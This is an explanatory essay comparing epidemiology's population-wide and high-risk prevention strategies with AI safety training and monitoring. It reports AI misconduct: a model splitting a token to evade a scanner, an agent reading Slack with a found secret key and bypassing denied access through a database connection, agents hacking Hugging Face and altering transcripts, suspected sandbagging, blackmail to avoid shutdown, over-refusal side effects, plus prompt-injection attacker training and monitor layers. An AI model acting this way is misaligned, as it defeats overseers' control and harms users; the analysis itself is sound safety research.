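# Population-wide and high-risk strategies for catching rare dangerous AI behavior

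## The two strategies in epidemiology and their counterparts in AI deployment

Preventive medicine has two ways of reducing a disease. A population-wide strategy lowers everyone's risk, including that of people already in little danger. Clean water and seat belts are examples. A high-risk strategy finds the few people in most danger, usually by screening, and acts only on them. Epidemiologists have argued over the balance between the two since the 1980s, and much of the argument starts from Geoffrey Rose's *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985).

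Companies that run large AI models face a similar choice. One model may handle millions of conversations and tasks, and in a very small share of them it does something dangerous, such as getting around a security restriction or giving a user instructions for making a poison gas. Researchers call a model's behavior misaligned when its users or developers did not want it and would object to it. The developer can retrain the model, which changes how it behaves everywhere, or monitor the conversations and stop the few that go wrong. Most developers do some of each, but effort is limited, and the reasons for putting more of it into one approach are often similar to those Rose gave for heart disease.

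### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose began with a question he liked to ask medical students: "Why did this patient get this disease at this time?" A doctor answers it by looking for differences between the patient and people who stayed well, such as genes, diet or smoking. Rose called these the causes of cases. He distinguished them from the causes of incidence (the rate at which new cases arise), which explain why one population has much more of a disease than another, or more than it had a generation earlier.

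Rose's main illustration compares the systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of middle-aged men in two groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by about the same proportion within each group, and Rose thought the reasons for this variation might well be the same in both, mainly genetic. But the whole London distribution was higher, so whatever had raised blood pressure there had acted on everyone. A researcher could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another without knowing why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

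A cause like that is hard to see from inside the population. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, every comparison of lung cancer patients with healthy people would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in inherited susceptibility. He also gave a real example: across British towns, cardiovascular death rates were higher where the drinking water was softer, with a correlation of 0.67 in magnitude, but the relation disappeared within Scotland because all the water there is soft.

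The two questions also lead to different remedies. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot gives the example of villages with a dirty water supply. A study of why some children in a village fall ill and others do not might find that the healthy ones come from families that boil their water, which would lead to advice about boiling. A study of why one village has more illness than another would lead to engineering works. Marmot also gives figures showing that a factor can be a poor predictor of who will die and still account for nearly all the deaths. In a large study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

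### Rose's case for and against each strategy

The high-risk strategy comes naturally to doctors, and Rose saw several advantages in it. The treatment fits the person, since a man with high cholesterol has a reason of his own to change his diet. That motivates both the patient and the doctor, who would otherwise be pressing advice on someone who was getting along without it. In one trial, Rose and his colleagues screened some 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with further signs of heart or lung trouble, and counseled a random half of them to stop. He called the results excellent, and thought this was because the men knew they had a special reason to quit. The strategy also puts scarce staff time where the need is greatest. And if a treatment has the same side effects for everyone, the people with the most to gain from it have the best balance of benefit to harm.

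He weighed this against the cost of screening, which has to start early in life and be repeated, and which tends to attract the people who need it least. He called the strategy palliative because it leaves the causes of the disease in place, so doctors must find the susceptible people in each new generation. The strategy also requires those people to eat, drink and smoke differently from everyone around them, which is hard to keep up.

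His more damaging objection was that doctors are bad at predicting disease. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 2 percent of the men had both the conventional risk factors and signs of ischemia, a poor blood supply to the heart. Over five years, 22 percent of these men had a heart attack, more than five times the 4 percent rate among all the men in the project. But 78 percent of this high-risk group had no heart attack, and 88 percent of the heart attacks occurred in men outside it.

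The same arithmetic is easiest to follow in Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, a condition whose likelihood rises steeply with the mother's age. Applied to 100,000 births, they come out like this:

| Mother's age | Births | Risk per 1,000 births | Affected births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78,000 | 0.7 | 54.6 |
| 30–34 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 20.8 |
| 35–39 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| 40–44 | 950 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
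| 45 and over | 50 | 34.6 | 1.7 |

A mother of 45 or over has about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30, but mothers under 30 are so numerous that they have about 55 of the 108 affected births, or 51 percent. Mothers of 40 and over have only 1,000 of the births, so despite their higher risk they have about 14 of the affected ones, or 13 percent. (Rose gave an overall risk of 1.5 per 1,000, but his figures for the separate age groups imply about 1.1.) Even a perfect intervention confined to mothers of 40 and over could reduce the number of affected births by at most 14. A measure that cut every mother's risk by 15 percent would reduce it by 16. Such a measure may not exist, but the example shows that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose thought this situation was common, though later critics have questioned how far it extends.

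Where it does hold, the population-wide strategy has great potential. Rose used data from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to calculate that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would prevent about 30 percent of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. He also called the strategy radical, because it addresses root causes, and thought it suited how people behave, since people don't have to be persuaded individually to avoid smoking once not smoking is normal.

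The main drawback of the population strategy is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure can do a population a great deal of good while doing hardly any for each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt, for example, will not need it in a given year. Patients therefore have little reason to cooperate, and doctors see few results. (Some writers use the same name for the arithmetic behind the paradox, that most cases come from people at low or moderate risk.) In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who praised Rose's reasoning in a talk, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 on the motorway instead of going after boy racers. John thinks people have good ethical reasons both to help those in most danger and to do the most good overall, and that these can conflict,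 so he does not put the complaint down to simple irrationality.

A further problem with treating everyone is that when each person's benefit is tiny, a tiny harm can outweigh it. Rose's example was a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, with a fatal complication rate of only about one in 1,000 a year. Harms that rare are hard to detect, yet they determine whether a mass program is worth having. He was therefore willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, was safe, but he thought people proposing to add something new, such as a drug, should have to produce evidence of safety. *Combating Disease Mongering*, an article on the overselling of treatments, complains that readers accepted his argument for shifting the whole population but forgot these warnings.

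Rose did not think the two strategies usually competed, and he expected many diseases to need both for a long time. But he considered treating susceptible people an interim measure, necessary while the causes of incidence were unknown or could not be controlled.

### Instances, sessions and the tools of each strategy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. To serve many users, a developer runs the same weights on many conversations at once. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one conversation or task. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the abstract model, the hardware that runs it, and the thread of a particular conversation with its memory. He argues that users are talking to something bound to the thread. An instance is close to this thread-bound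 entity, and one server may run many instances at once.

A single job can involve several instances. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, gives the case of one Claude instance directing others as subagents. Otherwise, instances work in isolation. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) points out that they have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only briefly, to do a subtask without information about the larger job.

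A session is one instance's entire conversation or task, including its messages, reasoning and actions. It is the natural counterpart of the patient, but researchers often count something smaller. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-5 series per 100,000 assistant turns (individual replies). In 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in a 20-turn session would be 1 − (1 − 0.000352)²⁰, or about 0.7 percent, roughly twenty times the rate per turn. The real share of sessions is likely to be lower because turns are probably not independent: a session with many calculations will have several occurrences,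 and most sessions will have none. Rates from different studies can't be compared directly until they are converted to the same unit.

In AI deployment, the population-wide strategy is a broad training fix, a change to a model's training that alters the behavior of all its instances. The high-risk strategy relies mainly on a monitor, usually another AI model or a small classifier, that reads sessions and flags suspicious ones.

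OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company used both strategies. It had allowed limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation backend, and a scanner for authentication tokens blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them as the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI paused access. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the model to remember them better, which is a broad training fix. It also built a monitor that reviews the entire session and can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

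When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It gave no counts. It also changed several things at about the same time, so it is unclear how much the retraining and the monitor each contributed to the later good record in use.

Not every monitor can intervene like this. In *Wink* (2026), language models classified about 8,000 coding-agent sessions a day, a tenth of the traffic, to measure how common misbehavior was. They found some in around 29 percent of those sessions, mostly the everyday failings of coding agents. A monitor serves the high-risk strategy only if a person or an automated system acts on its flags.

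Rose's high-risk strategy used risk factors to pick out patients who were mostly still well, whereas most AI monitors look for bad behavior already under way, which is more like catching a disease early. Developers can also screen for risk factors by giving extra scrutiny to sessions with powerful tools or unusual instructions before anything has gone wrong. Rose observed that minor disease is often the best predictor of major disease, and a monitor that pauses a session at the first sign of the model evading a restriction relies on the same pattern.

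### Why identical instances differ in risk

Some instances of a model can be more dangerous than others even though they all have the same weights. One major reason is that their prompts, meaning all the text they receive, differ. Companies that build products on a model usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product's users may never see. According to Anthropic, such a company can give Claude a persona, restrict what it will discuss, or expand what it will do within the limits of Anthropic's policies. An instance answering questions for an airline therefore starts with very different instructions from one writing violent fiction.

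Innocent differences in wording can also matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had gone through further training on data containing some insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on questions unrelated to code. In each comparison, the researchers asked the same model the same questions with and without a coding-related opening, such as a code template or a note about a Python programmer. Every coding opening raised the rate of misaligned answers, and the templates tended to raise it most.

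Tools also affect whether an instance misbehaves. An instance without network access cannot misuse a network. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so two instances with the same task can behave differently because a service was down for one of them.

Long tasks carry more risk than short ones, partly because they have more steps. If every step has the same one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous action, a task of 10 steps has a chance of about one in 10,000, and a task of 1,000 steps about one in 100. OpenAI found that its models forgot instructions on long runs, which suggests that the chance per step can rise as the work goes on.

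The remaining source of difference is chance. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the software normally draws each piece at random using probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that an output sampled from that query shows a given behavior. They found many queries with nonzero elicitation probabilities below 1 percent, including queries that the model refused nearly every time. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A broad training fix aims to lower these probabilities, while a monitor leaves them unchanged and tries to catch bad outputs when they occur.

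Rose believed that genetic differences tend to dominate in determining who falls ill within a population. Instances of one model have no such differences, so only circumstance and chance can explain why some go wrong and others don't. This reverses his thought experiment about smoking, in which everyone had the same exposure and only inherited differences could explain the cases. The weights are the one influence common to every session, so comparing bad sessions with good ones will not reveal their effect. Such a comparison may show that coding prompts are a risk factor, but not why this model goes wrong on them when some other model does not.

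Seeing the effect of the weights requires comparing models, as Rose compared Nairobi's hinterland with Whitehall. Williams and colleagues report hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. The weights may not explain all of these differences, because OpenAI also changed its system prompts over the period and the mix of conversations shifted. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate changed more while one model was deployed than from one model to the next.

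Unlike epidemiologists, AI developers can keep the opening of a real conversation fixed and have a different model write the next reply, which is close to giving a Kenyan nomad a London civil servant's life. In these simulations, the rate of hateful content rose from 12.2 to 20.2 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The real increase was much larger, so either the change of model accounts for only part of it or the simulation missed something.

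Many of the points in Rose's lists concern motivation and don't apply here, because no one has to persuade an instance to undergo retraining. The prevention paradox still applies. If a training fix lowers the chance of a dangerous action from three in 100,000 sessions to one in 100,000, no individual user will notice, but over a billion sessions it prevents 20,000 such actions. Rose's warning about clofibrate also applies, because a training change with a small bad side effect brings it into every session. His criticism that the high-risk strategy is palliative is stronger here than in medicine. A treated patient may stay well for years, but stopping one session doesn't change the weights, so the next session with the same prompt starts with the same risk.

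For human disease, *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* argues that the choice between the two strategies depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed, and the likelihood of achieving the desired reduction. For a deployed model, the choice similarly depends on how concentrated the danger is in a small share of queries, users or settings, and on whether a monitor can pick out the dangerous sessions among a vast number of harmless ones. Even a correct flag is of little use if it comes after the harm or if nobody acts on it. Rare failures are also hard to train away because developers may never have seen the behavior they need to remove. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The choice also depends on whether the two strategies interfere with each other, for instance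 if retraining makes the remaining failures harder for a monitor to recognize. Because all instances of a model share the same weights, they may fail together, which would make any calculation that treats each session as a separate patient unreliable.

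## The case for changing every instance through training

Once a developer moves a product to new weights, every session that starts afterward runs on them. A broad training fix therefore changes all instances at once, before any of them has done harm, and nobody has to predict which sessions will go wrong. A mistaken update spreads just as widely. The fix also reaches sessions that a monitor can't stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety testing, says that some requests from customers' software carry nothing that links them to earlier requests. OpenAI's monitor can send an alert about such a request but cannot reconstruct the session or pause it.

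### Most failures can come from ordinary sessions

Suppose a model runs 10 million sessions. In 9.99 million of them, the risk of a dangerous failure is one in a million. In the other 10,000, which might involve powerful tools or unusual instructions, it is one in 10,000. On average, the ordinary sessions produce about ten failures and the high-risk sessions produce one. Each high-risk session is a hundred times as likely to fail dangerously, but the ordinary sessions still account for about 91 percent of the failures.

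Even if monitoring stopped every failure in the high-risk group, about nine tenths of all failures would still happen. A training fix that lowered the risk in every session by only 10 percent would prevent 1.1 failures, slightly more than perfect monitoring would. A fix that halved the risk would prevent 5.5.

This result depends on the size of the high-risk group and how much riskier its sessions are. If a share *h* of sessions has *r* times the ordinary risk, that group produces a share *hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*) of the failures. Here *h* is 0.001 and *r* is 100, which gives 9 percent. For the group to produce half of the failures, *r* would have to be 999, a risk of about one in 1,000 per session. The example also assumes that the monitor reads only sessions the developer selected in advance. A monitor that reads every session and looks for the dangerous behavior itself can also catch failures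 outside the high-risk group, but it has to find about 11 failures among 10 million sessions.

Rose's pattern still appears in medicine. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues used 29 years of follow-up on a population sample and found that most dementia arose among people at normal risk. Most people at high risk did not develop it in that time. They concluded that programs aimed only at the high-risk group were unlikely to reduce dementia incidence much.

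The evidence for AI is thinner. In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. The company's monitor flagged 34 of the results, about one in 1,600, for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to create the accounts directly in the database.

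Little in either request would have marked the session as dangerous in advance. A developer could count access to credentials and live databases as a risk factor, but that would probably put much everyday coding in the high-risk group.

### How developers change a model's behavior

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples, often conversations that show how it should behave. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers can make a broad fix at any stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports alignment improvements ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading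 in reinforcement learning.

Adding more demonstrations of good behavior to the training data shows a model what to do but not why, and the same demonstrations can fit several different reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications for a model's values that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the second by a liking for American culture. They then trained one copy of a small model on synthetic documents discussing the first specification and another copy on documents discussing the second, and fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

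The documents determined which lesson each model drew from the same examples. This matters for rare failures because a developer can't demonstrate the right behavior in every situation, so they have to rely on the model drawing the intended lesson.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In fictional dilemmas, for example, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment was assessed during training at Anthropic, and that agentic misalignment was among the problems found. Training on the documents before fine-tuning made the behavior much rarer in the models Li and colleagues tested, even though the fine-tuning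 examples were simple chats without tools.

Developers can also change what reinforcement learning rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small number of these into an otherwise standard training run and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and used the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). The model also improved on tests unrelated to health when they used only health conversations, and it improved on health when they left out health and science.

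That is encouraging for a population-wide strategy because developers may not need to foresee the setting in which a model will go wrong. But a benchmark average can improve while a failure that happens once in a million sessions remains just as frequent.

OpenAI relied on similar transfer with Astra. During training, it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they came up. OpenAI then gave Astra very hard hacking exercises with tempting but forbidden servers nearby. Astra had not been trained specifically for this situation, but it left the servers alone.

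A third approach trains a model to reason from written rules. OpenAI describes its public Model Spec as a target to train toward and test against, not a claim that its models already behave that way. Anthropic gives its constitution for Claude a central role in training. In one version, called deliberative alignment, the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations that contain both answers that follow the rules and the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This teaches the model to apply the rules as it reasons about a request, which should help with requests that no example covered.

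Li and colleagues found that models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Explaining the purpose of each rule reduced this more than adding detailed subrules did.

### Training against an automated attacker

The methods so far depend on people, or models following their instructions, to think of useful situations. Developers can also train a second model to search for situations in which the first one fails. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections. These are instructions planted in material such as a webpage or an email to make a model act against its user's wishes. The attacker and a varied group of defender models train at the same time, and one round works like this:

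1. The software chooses a task for a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result.
2. It gives the attacker a harmful goal, for example making the defender send a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker drafts some text, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the text until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, such as text in the wrong format. An invalid attack earns no reward.
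5. The defender carries on with its task, with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The usual alternative is a fixed collection of attacks from human testers, other models or real incidents. Wallace and colleagues argue that these collections are too small. A model soon learns to resist the patterns in them but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. When the attacker and the model both keep learning, the attacker earns no reward for attacks that have stopped working, so it has to find new ones.

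OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the resulting attacker broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of scenarios unlike those it had trained on, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. The company had earlier used, against its Atlas browser, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the aim was to patch weaknesses before criminals could exploit them.

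This is prevention in Rose's sense, since the developer removes a weakness before it harms anyone. But it covers only part of the danger. GPT-Red looks for attacks that a hostile outsider could write, and nobody was attacking Astra when it took the key and read the Slack messages.

### OpenAI's main lever

OpenAI states the population-wide position unusually clearly in the Astra system card. It calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in a large public deployment, and adds that "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI values monitoring mainly because it shows how its models misbehave, which helps OpenAI improve their training. It treats the monitor's ability to stop a session as an additional layer of protection. In Rose's terms, OpenAI studies the cases partly to learn about the causes of incidence.

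OpenAI also uses the other strategy. It monitors nearly all of Astra's tool use, which it says takes significant computing power. Before the launch, it had listed monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity alongside training the model to respect safety restrictions. But the monitor runs in parallel with the model and doesn't approve each action first, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor may also miss misaligned behavior.

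Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its misbehavior than its predecessor's did. That gives OpenAI another reason to rely on training, but also makes it harder to tell whether the training worked. The news site Transformer highlighted that OpenAI admitted it probably could not catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed on tests. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, reported being "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

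The position is therefore hard to defend without an independent way to check a model's alignment. OpenAI partly accepts this and has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

### What the harmless sessions pay

The prevention paradox is the best argument against broad fixes. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, a review article, explains the paradox through the number needed to treat, the number of people who must be treated for one to benefit. In the example of 10 million sessions, a fix that halves every risk must change 2 million ordinary sessions to prevent one failure, but only 20,000 high-risk ones.

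A session costs no more to run on new weights than on old ones, so a large number needed to treat is no problem if the fix is harmless. *Combating Disease Mongering* notes that side effects in medicine can include anxiety and coming to think of oneself as a patient. The equivalents for a language model are refusing reasonable requests, adding needless warnings and stopping too often to ask permission. If the fix in the example caused one wrongful refusal in every 1,000 sessions, it would turn away 10,000 users to prevent 5.5 failures, or about 1,800 users per failure. That many refusals might be justified if the failure is help with a nerve agent, but not if it is a deleted spreadsheet.

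Astra's overall results suggest that the trade is not inevitable. On difficult conversations drawn from real use, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while also being less likely to refuse harmless ones or lecture the user. In biology, where the possible harm is greatest, there was a cost:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to the most dangerous requests | 0.943 | 0.998 |
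| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In OpenAI's test, unsafe responses to the most dangerous requests nearly disappeared, while wrongful refusals doubled, from about 1.1 to 2.2 percent. If one in 100 of the 10 million sessions involved biology questions like these, the change would add about 1,100 wrongful refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, found a larger increase, from 1 to 4.7 percent. It tested Astra with safeguards in place and counted blocked answers as well as refusals by the model, so training may not explain all of the increase. Filters meant to catch a few dangerous users can also block answers to harmless ones.

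The burden can fall heavily on one group, such as security defenders, who often write a small working attack to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks with its normal safeguards and 92 percent with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a stricter standard, which the company switches on for accounts that look risky. So everyone can use the same weights without bearing the same burden. But someone must first decide who is trustworthy and who is risky, which brings back the prediction problem that a broad fix was supposed to avoid.

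The design of the training can also limit the burden. OpenAI warns that a model can look safer just by refusing more or becoming less capable. GPT-Red's defenders must finish their original task to earn their reward, which discourages them from refusing everything. OpenAI reports that it checked for over-refusal and lost ability and found no harm to normal capabilities. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model became harder to push into giving bad health advice but answered requests for helpful advice as well as the comparison model did.

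Caution is harder to add without burdening users when it means interrupting them. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a policy on when to get approval, for instance before a purchase. In workplace tests designed to invite mistakes, showing the policy to GPT-5.6 Sol cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, or 108 fewer per 1,000 tasks. For Astra, the rate went from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, or four fewer per 1,000. As models make fewer mistakes, users will face more interruptions for each mistake the policy prevents, unless the models also learn to ask less often.

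## The case for finding and stopping the few dangerous instances

Some of Rose's critics in epidemiology also objected to burdening people who were never in much danger, and thought better screening could avoid this. Bruce Charlton attacked the population strategy in a 1995 essay, *A critique of Geoffrey Rose's 'population strategy' for preventive medicine*. Critics sometimes treated the two strategies as if only one could be right. *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, an annotated university reading list, faults one article for this because Rose saw a need for both. A more serious challenge came from researchers who accepted Rose's arithmetic but asked whether it would still hold once doctors got better at identifying who was at risk.

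### Better prediction of who is at risk

Rose had compared slightly lowering a single risk factor in everyone with treating only the people who had a lot of it. In his day, doctors typically prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients whose total cholesterol passed a threshold, which Rose put at 6.2 millimoles per liter. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that doctors had since begun to estimate a patient's overall risk of heart disease from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors, and to treat the patients whose overall risk was high. Almost everyone who already had heart disease would get a statin, whatever their cholesterol. Manuel and colleagues therefore repeated Rose's comparison using overall risk instead of a single factor. Rose had said that screening should aim at overall risk, so they were comparing the population strategy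 with the version of the high-risk strategy he would have preferred.

Zulman and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Merits of Population-Based and Targeted Prevention Strategies*, made a similar comparison by simulation. They used risk factor data from a large American health survey to model more than 100 million people aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. They then estimated how many cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, each strategy would prevent over five years:

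| Strategy | Share of people treated | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mild measure for everyone | 100% | 0.75 million |
| Treatment for those with the highest LDL cholesterol | 25% | 0.79 million |
| Treatment for those with the highest overall risk | 25% | 1.56 million |
| Stronger measure for everyone | 100% | 1.87 million |

Both targeted strategies treated a quarter of the population, but choosing that quarter by overall risk prevented about twice as many events as choosing it by LDL cholesterol. The stronger measure for everyone prevented the most events, but it treated 62 people for each event prevented, compared with 19 when doctors targeted overall risk. On these figures, it prevented 0.31 million more events than targeting overall risk and reached about 86 million more people, or roughly 280 extra people for each extra event prevented.

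That is worthwhile if the measure is harmless. But Zulman and colleagues found that even slight side effects greatly increased the advantage of targeting by overall risk. Less accurate risk predictions reduced that advantage only modestly.

The public health researcher Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied to this criticism that better risk prediction does not make population-wide prevention unnecessary. A risk score can identify people in danger, but it doesn't remove the causes of that danger. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010) describes broad measures that involve no treatment, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of the salt in processed foods. Side effects are a much weaker objection to measures like these than to giving everyone a drug.

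A broad training fix can resemble the salt policy, with no apparent downside for ordinary users, or the drug, with side effects. For example, the change that made Astra safer on dangerous biology requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. When a fix has such side effects, the simulation's result favors monitoring. Rose's complaint that doctors are bad at predicting disease is also weaker here, because it applies only to monitors that choose in advance which sessions to read.

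If a monitor covers a share *c* of all sessions and flags a share *s* of the dangerous ones it covers, and the response stops a share *t* of those it flags in time, monitoring prevents *c* × *s* × *t* of the harm. With 99 percent coverage, 80 percent sensitivity and a response that is in time for three in four flagged sessions, the share prevented is about 59 percent. A training fix would have to cut the risk in every session by 59 percent to do as well. These numbers are illustrative, and much of the dispute is over the real values of *s* and *t*.

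### What testing cannot confirm

A developer who retrains a model to remove a rare behavior can't yet verify that it is gone. If the new model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* test sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* sessions without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million sessions, they would need about 30 million test sessions without one.

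Even that many tests would be conclusive only if they resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both issues for fixed sets of tests, including the possibility that a model recognizes it is being tested. The company combines these tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, in which the auditor tries to bring out bad behavior. Real use also provides more sessions than testing can. A product with 10 million sessions a day will have run 30 million within three days, and a monitor can check them all for failures. Because the monitor may miss some cases, finding none wouldn't prove that the behavior is gone, but a single confirmed case would show that it still occurs.

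Tests are also limited because somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. They also ran an unsanctioned message board, which left behind about 1.2 million file fragments. It seems unlikely that anyone would have written a test for this beforehand.

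*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the incident afterward. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought and often ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Someone who only retrained the model and kept no records could not have reconstructed the incident. But some of the models involved had tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done, so a monitor that relies only on transcripts is vulnerable to tampering.

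### From probes to people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that watches the company's internal use of its models. The aim is for responders to intervene before an incident escalates. The system has four automated layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero, and then people:

1. **Layer 0, activation probes.** As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that turns these numbers into a score for some behavior, such as cheating. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the score costs almost nothing extra.
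2. **Layer 1, a model-based reviewer.** A language model reviews what happened in the session. It can compare the agent's instructions with its actions, whereas a probe supplies only a number.
3. **Layer 2, an investigative agent.** A reviewer judges the material it receives. An agent can also go looking for more, for example by opening related files or logs.
4. **Layer 3, automated investigation.** A further investigation without people can assemble the evidence on cases that still look serious.
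5. **Human response.** People take over and decide what to do about the incident.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, built a probe to detect reward hacking, a form of misaligned behavior. Its researchers compared a model's average activations on different kinds of simple synthetic code examples, which gave them a direction in activation space that accompanies cheating. To check that the direction didn't just reflect a peculiarity of the code, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers designed to run fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in a faint signal. Neither passage was cheating code, so the direction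 seems to track the general idea of cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. This supports starting with probes, especially if models can hide their intentions in writing. But reward hacking occurred in 50 to 96 percent of attempts across the three open-source models and three benchmarks Goodfire studied, so researchers had plenty of cases on which to check their probes. For a behavior that occurs once in a million sessions, they may have only a few real cases, or none.

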